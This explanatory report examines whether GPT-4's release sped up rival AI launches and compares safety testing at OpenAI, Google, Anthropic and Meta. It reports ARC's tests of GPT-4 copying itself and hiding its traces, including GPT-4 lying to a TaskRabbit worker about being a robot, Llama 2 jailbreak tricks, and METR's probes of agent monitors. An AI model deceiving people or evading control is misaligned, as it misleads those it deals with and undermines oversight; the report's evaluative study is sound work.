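Most AI launches in spring 2023 came too soon after GPT-4 for it to have caused them. The evidence for the rest of the year is mixed. Developers released more models than in 2022, and some newcomers built a model within months. But rivals needed about a year to match GPT-4, and OpenAI took more than two years to release GPT-5.

### The main launches in order

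The table counts days from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023.

| Event | Date in 2023 | Days | Early or later response |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Google announces Bard | 6 February | −36 | Early |
| Anthropic releases Claude | 14 March | 0 | Early |
| Baidu launches Ernie Bot | 16 March | +2 | Early |
| Google opens Bard to the public | 21 March | +7 | Early |
| Google merges Brain and DeepMind | 20 April | +37 | Unclear: they were already cooperating, but the date of the decision is unknown |
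| Anthropic releases Claude 2 | 11 July | +119 | Unclear: start date unknown |
| Meta releases Llama 2 | 18 July | +126 | Early |
| Google announces Gemini | 6 December | +267 | Mixed: probably started early, later aimed at GPT-4 |

Llama 2 counts as early, although it came out four months after GPT-4, because Meta had been training it since January.

A company that decided on 15 March to build a new model in response to GPT-4 could hardly have released it before July. Elon Musk's start-up xAI, one of the fastest developers of the year, needed about four months to build its first chatbot. Upgrades are quicker, and Anthropic released Claude 1.3 on 18 April, five weeks after the original, according to *Timeline of Claude*. Of the models in the table, then, only Claude 2 and Gemini came out late enough to have been started in response to GPT-4, and Google had probably started Gemini before GPT-4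 came out.

Google and Baidu had both announced their launch plans in early February, before GPT-4 came out. Baidu kept to the date the press had already reported. Google had said only that it would open Bard within weeks, so GPT-4 could have brought that launch forward by a week or two, but not by months.

The date of a later launch is weaker evidence of its cause. Google launched Gemini 267 days after GPT-4, which is equally consistent with a response to GPT-4, a response to ChatGPT, or Jeff Dean's plan to pool Google's chips.

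### Inflection, Amazon, Mistral and xAI

Inflection AI released Pi, a chatbot for friendly personal conversation, on 2 May 2023. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had started the company with Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so Pi was at most an early response to GPT-4. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June, and in November it announced a larger model, Inflection-2, which it called the second most capable language model in the world, after GPT-4.

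Amazon announced Bedrock on 13 April, 30 days after GPT-4's release, though it had probably started building the service before GPT-4 came out. Bedrock lets Amazon's cloud customers use models from several developers, including Anthropic and Amazon itself. Amazon added Claude 2 on 23 August, and on 25 September it agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. That gave Amazon a partnership similar to the one Microsoft had formed with OpenAI before GPT-4's release.

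Of the four, Mistral is the clearest later response by date, because three former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in Paris that spring, after GPT-4 came out. On 27 September it released Mistral 7B, a small model with open weights, after what it described as three months of intense work. But Mistral compared the model with Llama 2, not GPT-4, so the founding date is weak evidence that the company was responding to GPT-4.

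Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, five days before GPT-4's release, and announced it publicly on 12 July. In early November xAI announced Grok, a chatbot that it called the best it could do with two months of training. It also said it had developed the underlying model over four months, so the two months probably cover only part of the work. In xAI's own tests, Grok scored 73.0% on the MMLU exam questions and 63.2% on the HumanEval programming problems, above GPT-3.5 and below GPT-4 on both.

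xAI prepared Grok in about the 100 days that Google gave its Bard team, although Google already had a model to build on. A new company could evidently build a model very quickly in 2023 if it had money, chips and experienced staff. Mistral and xAI had both hired people who had built large models elsewhere, so part of the work was done before either company existed.

### More models, mostly open ones

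Researchers count new models in several ways. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* defines a "foundation model" as an exceptionally large model, trained on a massive dataset, that can do many different tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the development of AI, keeps a list of "notable" models. A model can qualify if it improved on the best result in a recognised test, has more than 1,000 citations, is historically important or has many users.

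Epoch AI also counts "large-scale" models, those that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Training at that scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024).

| New models | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Foundation models | 27 | 72 | 149 | – | – |
| Notable models | 78 | 91 | 119 | 98 | 95 |
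| Large-scale models | – | 21 | 42 | – | – |

All three counts rose in 2023, but growth did not speed up in all of them. The number of foundation models grew by 167% in 2022 and 107% in 2023, so its percentage growth slowed. The number of notable models grew by 17% in 2022 and 31% in 2023. It then fell in each of the next two years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), although competition hardly eased.

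The count of notable models also changes as Epoch AI adds older models to its list. The 2024 edition of the index listed 89 notable models for 2023, and the 2026 edition listed 119. Part of the apparent fall since 2023 may therefore disappear in later editions.

The type of model matters more than the total for judging GPT-4's effect, because its main competitors were closed. Stanford HAI counted 98 open foundation models in 2023, up from 32 in 2022. Closed models, which developers kept to themselves or offered only through a controlled service, rose from 40 to 51, an increase of little more than a quarter. Open models account for 66 of the 77 additional models in 2023.

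Meta's first LLaMA leaked shortly before GPT-4's release, and Llama 2 was free to download from July. These models made it cheap to produce other open models. That lower cost is a simpler explanation for much of the increase than a race to match GPT-4.

Yearly totals also can't separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of ChatGPT, which came out only fifteen weeks earlier. Nearly all the models that companies rushed out in response to ChatGPT count toward the 2023 total, as do any rushed out in response to GPT-4.

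### Gaps between one company's models

If a company sped up, the time between its main models should have shortened. The table gives the number of days between their announcements. OPT was a large language model that Meta released in May 2022.

| Company | Last gap before GPT-4 | Gap under way at, or starting with, GPT-4's release | Next gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 to GPT-4: 1,020 | GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo: 237 | GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o: 189 |
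| Google | LaMDA to PaLM: 321 | PaLM to PaLM 2: 401 | PaLM 2 to Gemini: 210 |
| Anthropic | None | Claude to Claude 2: 119 | Claude 2 to Claude 3: 237 |
| Meta | OPT to LLaMA: 297 | LLaMA to Llama 2: 144 | Llama 2 to Llama 3: 275 |

The gaps between Google's releases got shorter. Gemini came out 210 days after PaLM 2 and was a much bigger project, so this is decent evidence that Google was moving faster. Baidu also moved quickly, taking 215 days to get from Ernie Bot to Ernie 4.0.

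Meta's releases, by contrast, came further apart. Llama 3, which Meta clearly aimed at GPT-4, took nearly twice as long as Llama 2. Anthropic also took about twice as long to release Claude 3 as Claude 2. A model that can compete with GPT-4 takes more chips and training than one that competes with GPT-3.5. A company that raises its target may therefore work harder and still release its next model later, so a longer gap between launches isn't enough to show a lack of urgency.

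The results also depend on which models count. OpenAI appears to have sped up, from a gap of 1,020 days before GPT-4 to 237 days between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-4 Turbo was an improved GPT-4, not a new generation. If ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 model counts as a main release, the gap before GPT-4 shrinks to 104 days and OpenAI appears to have slowed down. Anthropic had no public model before March 2023, so it has no earlier gap to compare.

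### How long rivals took to match GPT-4

The best-known chatbot ranking at the time was Chatbot Arena, a public website. Researchers from several American universities and one in Abu Dhabi, working under the name LMSYS, set it up in spring 2023. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one of the answers, a tie or "both are bad" before seeing the names, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Hiding the names stops people from voting for a model just because it is famous.

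The site turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives odds of about 10 to 1.

At first the site adjusted ratings after every vote, using the Elo system from chess. Suppose each vote can move a rating by up to 4 points, and model A has a predicted 64% chance of beating model B. If A wins, it gains 4 × 0.36, or about 1.4 points, and B loses the same amount. If A loses, it drops about 2.6 points, because the result was more surprising. Elo gives recent results more influence, which suits chess players because they improve or decline. Most versions of a language model don't change after release, so the order of the votes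 should not matter.

In December 2023 Chatbot Arena switched to the Bradley-Terry method, which finds the set of ratings that best predicts all the votes together. The site had over 130,000 votes by then, and the new ratings were significantly more stable, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) records that GPT-4 joined Chatbot Arena in early May 2023. Later that month, after 27,000 votes, it was in first place. It still led in July, followed by two versions of Claude. Claude 3 Opus, the largest of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, took first place on 26 March 2024, 378 days after GPT-4's release. "It took that year for anyone else to catch up", Willison (2024) told the technology site Ars Technica.

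Opus led by 1253 to 1251, according to MSPoweruser's *Claude 3 Opus beats OpenAI's GPT-4 in important chatbot ranking*. By the formula above, a two-point lead means voters should prefer Opus 50.3% of the time, which is practically a tie. An updated GPT-4 soon retook the lead.

Opus overtook GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released the previous November, rather than the original GPT-4. The Decoder noted that Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model, was also ahead of the March 2023 version, and that the much cheaper Haiku was level with it. The first rival to pass the original was probably Bard, by then running on Gemini Pro, which rose to second place on 26 January 2024, 318 days after GPT-4's release. Bard could search the web during these comparisons and GPT-4 could not, so the comparison was a little unfair.

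The ratings record what visitors liked, and people may like an answer for its style. Anyone can vote many times, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the published votes don't identify the voter. Test scores avoid these problems and lead to nearly the same conclusion.

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index, which combines results from more than 50 tests, for 356 days, until Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. Epoch AI puts the lead at 352 days because it dates Opus to 29 February. In Google's own tests, Gemini Ultra roughly matched GPT-4 on text earlier, 267 days after GPT-4's release, but the public did not get that model until February 2024.

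Competitors took between ten and a half and twelve and a half months after GPT-4's release to catch up. They were further behind in development, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about nineteen months before Claude 3 came out.

Rivals seem to have caught up with GPT-4 slightly faster than with GPT-3, even though GPT-4 was far more expensive to copy. Catching up with GPT-4 took them a year. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, and the Israeli company AI21 released Jurassic-1, a model of about the same size, more than fourteen months later, in August 2021. This is only one earlier case, however, and matching a model's size is easier than matching its abilities.

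### Money and chips

Several rivals reached GPT-4's scale at nearly the same time. This list shows the earliest models that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Days after GPT-4 | Training operations (× 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection | 22 November 2023 | 253 | 1.0 |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | 6 December 2023 | 267 | 5.0 |
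| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | 16 January 2024 | 308 | 1.2 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 26 February 2024 | 349 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | 356 | 1.6 |

No other developer announced a model of this size for eight months, and then five did within fifteen weeks. Some of the estimates are rough. Epoch AI inferred the figure for Claude 3 Opus from its test scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models of known size. But the grouping of the dates doesn't depend on the exact estimates.

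This is the best evidence from release dates for a later response to GPT-4. The companies are American, Chinese and French, and the delay is about what one would expect if each had seen GPT-4 in March, then raised money, obtained chips and trained a model. GPT-4 had also just shown that training at this scale was worth the cost.

But the same grouping would appear if the companies had all been waiting for chips. Nvidia's H100, a much faster chip for training, became available in large numbers during 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes a surge that year in the computing power of AI chips sold, with slower growth since. Rahman and colleagues linked the growing size of the largest models to rising investment and better hardware, trends that started well before GPT-4. A company that had wanted to train such a model since 2021 might not have finished it until the winter of 2023.

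Investment is harder to classify because GPT-4 may have had some of its effect through it. Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI came before GPT-4 and can't have been a result of it. Inflection's $1.3 billion and Amazon's commitment to Anthropic came afterwards, and investors who had used GPT-4 may have been more willing to invest. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, close to the $450 million in funding it had announced in May. If GPT-4 helped Anthropic raise that money, an analysis that controlled for investment would also remove part of GPT-4's effect.

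ChatGPT complicates this too, since its 100 million users had already convinced many investors before GPT-4 came out. The dates when each company ordered its chips and approved its large training run would help separate the two effects, but the companies have mostly not published them. Orders placed in January would suggest a response to ChatGPT, while orders placed in April would suggest a response to GPT-4.

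### The wait for GPT-5

OpenAI did not hurry to train a successor to GPT-4. In late March 2023 an open letter, which Musk signed, called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Sam Altman replied at an MIT event on 13 April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May he told a Senate hearing that the company had no plans to start within six months. Altman had an interest in calming critics, but his statements are consistent with GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025, 877 days after GPT-4.

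OpenAI said it was working on other things on top of GPT-4, and in 2023 it concentrated on making the model cheaper and more useful. If GPT-4 had set off a general race to build larger models as fast as possible, one would expect the leading company to have joined in, though a company with a year's lead has less need to, as Armstrong and colleagues' model also implies.

The wait between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was shorter than the 1,020 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so it was not a slowdown. OpenAI also released several models in between, any of which it could have called GPT-5. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, came out that autumn. GPT-4.5 followed in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about three times as much training computation as GPT-4.

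Epoch AI found dramatic progress both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the tests that mattered in each period, so the long interval before GPT-5 didn't mean a small improvement. Altman's statement rules out the possibility that OpenAI responded to its own success by immediately training a much larger model. But GPT-4 Turbo's appearance within eight months suggests that OpenAI still felt pressure to release products.

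### Release intervals in 2026

By 2026 companies were releasing models much more often than in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, 84 days after GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 49 days later. Anthropic took 70 days to go from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and another 42 to reach Opus 4.8. Its 119 days between Claude and Claude 2 had been quick for 2023.

The lead also changed hands faster. Seventeen models led Epoch AI's index between Claude 3 Opus and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's was o1's, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations, which are probably both true: GPT-4 was exceptionally far ahead when it came out, and competition has since become much fiercer.

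Epoch AI's method accounts for some of the contrast. It counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically significant. A company can also overtake itself, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini after 96 days. Seven weeks is therefore shorter than the time a rival typically needed to catch up. Many of the 2026 releases were also small upgrades, closer to Claude 1.3 than to Claude 2. The wait between whole generations also shortened, though less sharply. GPT-6 Astra was on the index by 16 September 2026, at most 405 days after GPT-5, which is under half the wait between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

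A model released within days of a leading rival may still be months behind it in capability. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* cites GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released within a week of Claude Opus 4.6, as an example of rivals catching up within days. Epoch AI scores GLM-5 at 146.5 and Opus 4.6 at 155.6. OpenAI's o3, available in April 2025, had already scored 147.1, so GLM-5 was closer to ten months behind than to one week. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models as a group trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026.

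These shorter intervals are hard to attribute to GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending quadrupled in the three years after GPT-4's release. Developers also learned to improve finished models without training new ones from scratch, and AI took over some of the work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which write and test software largely on their own, was doubling about every month.

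## Safety testing before release, compared across companies

OpenAI spent at least six months testing and correcting GPT-4, and it published a long account of the work. Among its competitors in 2023, only Meta published anything as detailed. Most companies did not disclose when they finished training a model, so the length of their testing before release is unknown. The evidence on whether competition shortened testing is mostly scattered, and much of it dates from 2024 or later.

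### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4

In August 2022, the month it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it. More than 50 took part, from fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear risk, chemistry, law and healthcare. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model, retrained it to correct some of the problems they found, and tested it again. Its system card gives six months for safety work before launch (eight in an early text), but this excludes some earlier work, such as testing unfinished versions.

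The experts found that GPT-4 would help a criminal with some tasks much more than others. It could explain security holes in short pieces of code but was bad at writing programs to exploit them. It wrote realistic phishing emails when given background about a target.

In the most elaborate test, an expert connected GPT-4 to tools including a search engine for scientific papers, a database of molecules and a program that checks whether a chemical is on sale. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds that the expert could buy. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the expert's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had made a mistake or knew who the buyer was. The drug was harmless, but the same method might find substitutes for a dangerous substance.

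OpenAI then trained the model to refuse harmful requests, partly by using GPT-4 as a grader. The grader used written rules to sort each reply into a category, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering harmless ones. Rewarding answers was necessary because a model trained only to refuse can learn to refuse too much, and the early GPT-4 was already refusing innocent requests.

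By OpenAI's measurements, the launch version of GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On a standard test for toxic language, 0.73% of GPT-4's replies were toxic, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world.

OpenAI acknowledged that its assessment did not cover image input or custom fine-tuning, that it had designed and tested its safeguards mainly in English, and that most of its experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries. People could still get around the refusals with cleverly worded requests. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* (2023) pointed out that in one of the system card's examples, GPT-4 agrees to write a program that rates attractiveness by gender and race.

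The federation compared OpenAI's work with voluntary guidance that NIST, the US standards agency, published in January 2023. The guidance tells developers to identify, measure and reduce risks, and OpenAI's steps broadly matched it. But the guidance does not set a level of risk at which a developer should hold a model back, so OpenAI decided for itself when GPT-4 was safe enough.

### Whether GPT-4 could copy itself

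One of OpenAI's outside testers, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this system, given a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to stop, all on its own.

ARC split the problem into smaller tasks for GPT-4, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open language model on a new server and hiding its own traces. In the best-known example, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should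 not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

ARC concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources, but ARC had tested only early versions. The version OpenAI released could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and both improvements could help with such tasks.

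ARC also could not fine-tune the model, so its test could have missed abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. For example, the test would not have shown whether GPT-4 could learn to set up servers reliably from a few hundred worked examples. OpenAI wrote in its system card that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a reliable judgement, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

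The ARC team later became a separate organisation called METR. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a statement that METR should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. METR called the tests informal pilots or research collaborations. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, lacked the access a proper evaluation requires, and had no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. If ARC had found something alarming, it would have had no right to warn the public. In 2023, ARC had already called its testing up to then "insufficient for many reasons", the Federation of American Scientists reported.

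### Bing users got GPT-4 first

Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she objected to the precedent, though she did not think the model was a huge risk. She thought OpenAI would need safety processes that people reliably followed once its models became more powerful.

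Campbell's account is good evidence because she gave it under oath and in her own name. She was testifying in Musk's case against OpenAI, her former employer, but she agreed under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that in her "speculative opinion" its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. If the Indian test took place before the Bing preview opened on 7 February 2023, members of the public were using GPT-4 less than about six months after OpenAI finished training it.

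Soon after the preview began, the chatbot compared one reporter to Hitler and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, after finding that long conversations could confuse the model.

OpenAI did not run its internal adversarial tests of GPT-4's launch version until 10 March, 31 days after the Bing preview opened, so Bing's users had been talking to an earlier version that had missed that last round of work. GPT-4 caused no comparable scandal when it reached ChatGPT, which suggests that Bing's problems came from the earlier version or from the way Microsoft had set it up, and that more testing could have caught them.

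The new Bing is the clearest case of competition cutting short GPT-4's own testing. Microsoft was hurrying to challenge Google in search because ChatGPT had given it an opportunity. GPT-4's release can't have caused the hurry, because the new Bing launched five weeks earlier.

### What Google and Anthropic published

The tests of PaLM 2 that Google published in May 2023 were mostly automated and measured how often the model produced toxic language or showed social bias in several languages. Such tests are better at measuring how often ordinary use turns offensive than at finding out what a determined criminal could do with the model, because no one is trying new ways to misuse it. Google did not disclose when it had finished training PaLM 2. By the time it published the tests, it had already opened Bard over its own reviewers' objections.

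Anthropic ran an automated test of Claude 2 on a large set of harmful requests and checked some results by hand. It reported a twofold improvement over the previous model, but this is hard to interpret without the previous model's failure rate, since halving a rate of 10% leaves many more failures than halving one of 0.2%. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* also lists ARC and HELM, a Stanford University benchmarking project, among the outsiders that had evaluated the company's systems. METR's disclaimer also applies to ARC's evaluation.

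Google was more systematic with Gemini. The Gemini Team's December 2023 paper separates tests that developers used during training from "assurance" tests by people outside the development team. The assurance testers reported their results to the developers but kept the questions secret so nobody could train the model to pass. They looked for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, persuasion and biological hazards. Outside groups also tested Gemini, but Google did not name them.

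When Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December, it said it was still completing safety checks, including red teaming by outsiders. It released Ultra to the public in February 2024. Google had hurried the announcement more than the release, and the two-month gap is one of the few signs in this period of a company holding back a nearly finished model. Under Fudenberg and Koh's theory, fear of a shared disaster would explain such a delay, but a shortage of chips to serve millions of users would explain it equally well.

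The newcomers published much less. Mistral warned that the chat version of its first model had no moderation mechanisms and invited other developers to help add some. xAI advertised that Grok would answer "spicy" questions that most other chatbots rejected. Grok's short model card mentioned adversarial testing by early users but gave no results.

Both companies were trying to catch up, so this fits the finding from the simulated AI race that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. But the companies were only a few months old and may simply not have hired anyone to do the testing yet. Their models were also weaker than GPT-4 and probably less dangerous.

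### Meta's tests of Llama 2

More than 350 people red-teamed Llama 2, including Meta employees, contractors and staff of outside firms. Touvron and colleagues report that some were experts in subjects such as election fraud, cybersecurity and civil rights. After a short briefing, each tester joined a small team that focused on one kind of harm or one way of attacking the model.

They found several tricks that worked on early versions. One was to ask for a song or a story, because the model would write in fiction what it refused to say directly. Another was to phrase the request in positive language. Some early versions would even call a request inappropriate and then answer it.

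Meta measured progress by how many prompts per hour each tester could find that made the model break its rules. Over several rounds, the figure for the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 1.8 to 0.45. At the later rate, 350 testers would still find more than 150 such prompts in an hour. About 90% of the prompts that worked on one version failed on the next.

Meta also compared Llama 2-Chat with other chatbots on 1,974 hostile prompts, of which 623 were conversations with more than one exchange. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were comparable to or lower than those of the other models. ChatGPT and Falcon, an open model, came next, followed by two other open models, MPT and Vicuna.

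Touvron and colleagues warned that these results were probably biased in favour of Llama 2-Chat, because Meta had trained it to follow the company's own content standards and then used similar standards to grade every model. A model can also have a low violation rate without being useful. Falcon did fairly well partly because its answers were only a sentence or two long, which left little room for anything harmful or helpful.

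All the models compared tended to break the rules more often in longer conversations. The Bing chatbot had the same weakness in February, and a test of only single questions would have missed it in both cases.

Two automated tests show how much of Llama 2's safety came from fine-tuning.

| Model | Truthful and informative answers | Toxic answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| First LLaMA (65 billion) | 48.71% | 21.77% |
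| Llama 2, base model (70 billion) | 50.18% | 24.60% |
| Llama 2-Chat (70 billion) | 64.14% | 0.01% |
| ChatGPT | 78.46% | 0.20% |

Llama 2-Chat was less toxic than ChatGPT but also less truthful. Anyone could also download the base model, which was slightly more toxic than the first LLaMA. Meta had chosen not to filter toxic text out of the training data, partly so that developers could use the model to detect hate speech. It told developers to add substantial safety training before using the base model in a product, but had no practical way to enforce this.

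Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat because it lacked time to red-team it, one of the clearest cases from 2023 of a company delaying a model over incomplete testing. That version's violation rate looked similar to Falcon's, so it may have been the least safe of the Llama 2-Chat models. The decision also implies that Meta had a deadline, since it could have waited and released all four sizes together. Meta lost little by holding one back, because the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions covered most of the same uses.

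### The published record side by side

| Model | Time for testing | Outside testers | Main harms tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About seven months | More than 50 experts, including ARC | Twelve areas, from invented facts to weapons |
| PaLM 2 | Not disclosed | None reported | Toxic language and social bias |
| Claude 2 | Not disclosed | ARC tested Claude, version not stated | Harmful requests |
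| Llama 2 | Several months of red teaming; end of main training not disclosed | Contractors and outside firms | Crime, hate, bad advice and weapons |
| Gemini Ultra | Not disclosed, but included up to two months after the announcement | Groups Google did not name | Harmful content and dangerous abilities |

Askell and colleagues' argument implied that companies in a hurry would keep testing for faults that customers notice and neglect those that hurt other people. The record of 2023 supports this only weakly. OpenAI, Meta and Google all tested for help with weapons or similar dangers, which few customers would run into, but they published less about those tests. Meta gave its results on toxic language to two decimal places, while on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons it reported only that the findings were marginal and that it had dealt with them. Companies can have good reasons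 to keep the details of such tests private, but outsiders then can't check whether the tests were thorough.

### Did testing windows shrink?

Few figures from before 2023 are available for comparison. OpenAI finished training the model behind ChatGPT early in 2022 and released the chatbot at the end of November. Anthropic held the first Claude for more than nine months before release, and OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven. In March 2023, Baidu let its first users into Ernie Bot within days of finishing training, and Google opened Bard 34 days after asking its whole staff to test it.

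The earlier intervals were not all testing time, so this is less of a collapse than it looks. Before ChatGPT, a finished language model could sit unused because companies were unsure whether the public wanted it. Once they knew there was a market, they had a reason to release a model as soon as it was ready, and some of the time they saved had never gone into safety. Ernie Bot and Bard are also poor evidence about GPT-4's effect because they were early responses.

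OpenAI published GPT-4's system card on launch day, but the *GPT-4o System Card* is dated 8 August 2024, 87 days after that model's release in May. The delay matters somewhat less because the card concentrates on spoken conversation, which OpenAI released later than text. The card also describes outside assessments of the model's ability to act on its own, the subject of ARC's test in 2023. A late report doesn't necessarily mean that the testing was late or short, but outsiders can't tell at the time of release.

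The strongest evidence of a shorter window is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester said the company should be more cautious at this stage, not less. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, but all these claims come from its single investigation, which other outlets repeated.

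Comparing six months with a few days is also somewhat unfair, because the six months cover all of OpenAI's research, testing and corrections on GPT-4, while the few days cover only the evaluations by particular staff and outside groups. Even OpenAI tested GPT-4's launch version only four days before release. A fair comparison would count either the whole process or the last round for both models. Still, outside experts had months with early versions of GPT-4, and a group that gets a model for less than a week can't do the same work.

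Releases then became so frequent that a six-month testing period like GPT-4's would be hard to repeat. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 49 days after GPT-5.4. At that pace, testing each model for six months would mean having three or four in testing at any time. This is possible, but OpenAI would have to hold back each finished model for months while rivals sold theirs. Many 2026 releases were small upgrades, for which a company can reuse much of its earlier testing, so the testing period for each release probably had to shrink more than the total amount of testing did.

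### Shorter testing and worse testing

A company can shorten its testing without making it worse if it has better tools or more staff. Meta's comparison of chatbots needed nearly 6,000 human judgements for each model, or about 200 hours of work at two minutes each. An automated grader could make the same number of judgements in an afternoon. OpenAI was already building such tools in 2022, and wrote that one purpose was to compare versions of GPT-4 more quickly during training.

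Other parts of testing are much harder to speed up. The expert who tested GPT-4 on chemistry had to connect it to several tools, look for a compound, order it and wait for it to arrive. ARC had to learn what the model was good at before it could set difficult tasks. People also need time to fix the problems that tests find and check the fixes. Automated tests mostly look for known problems, so a company that relies on them can finish quickly but miss new ones.

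The reporting on OpenAI suggests that its tests became worse as well as shorter. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), another summary of the Financial Times report, the company was putting less time and fewer resources into reducing risks, and its tests had become less thorough. If better tools fully explained the change, the testers would have had little reason to complain about the quality of the work. But testers may also dislike automation that replaces their own judgement, and none of the eight sources shows that OpenAI released a dangerous model because of the shorter tests.

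Some outside testing has become deeper since 2023. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's reporting on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and in March 2026 it published another review, covering Claude Opus 4.6. METR also reported in 2026 that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had far more access to Anthropic than ARC had to OpenAI in 2023, and this time it could publish its criticism.

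The time allowed for testing and the amount of testing are both incomplete measures. Models in 2026 could do far more than GPT-4, including long tasks with little supervision, so there was much more to test. An AI company could double its testing staff and still understand its newest model less well than OpenAI understood GPT-4.

### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to score how much AI developers disclose. In October 2023, researchers led from Stanford University scored ten developers on 100 questions, such as whether a company discloses the wages of the people who label its data. The average was 37 out of 100, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Six months later, the researchers scored 14 developers on the same questions, and the average rose to 58. Part of the rise came from a change in method. The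 researchers searched for public information themselves in the first round, but in the second the companies submitted reports, some of which included previously unpublished information.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score had dropped to 40 by the end of 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

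The 2025 index used different questions and stricter standards, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. It also added four companies, which lowered the average. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last place with 14, while Alibaba scored 26 and DeepSeek 32, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The stricter standards don't fully explain the low scores, because IBM scored 95 under the same rules, ten points more than the best company of 2024.

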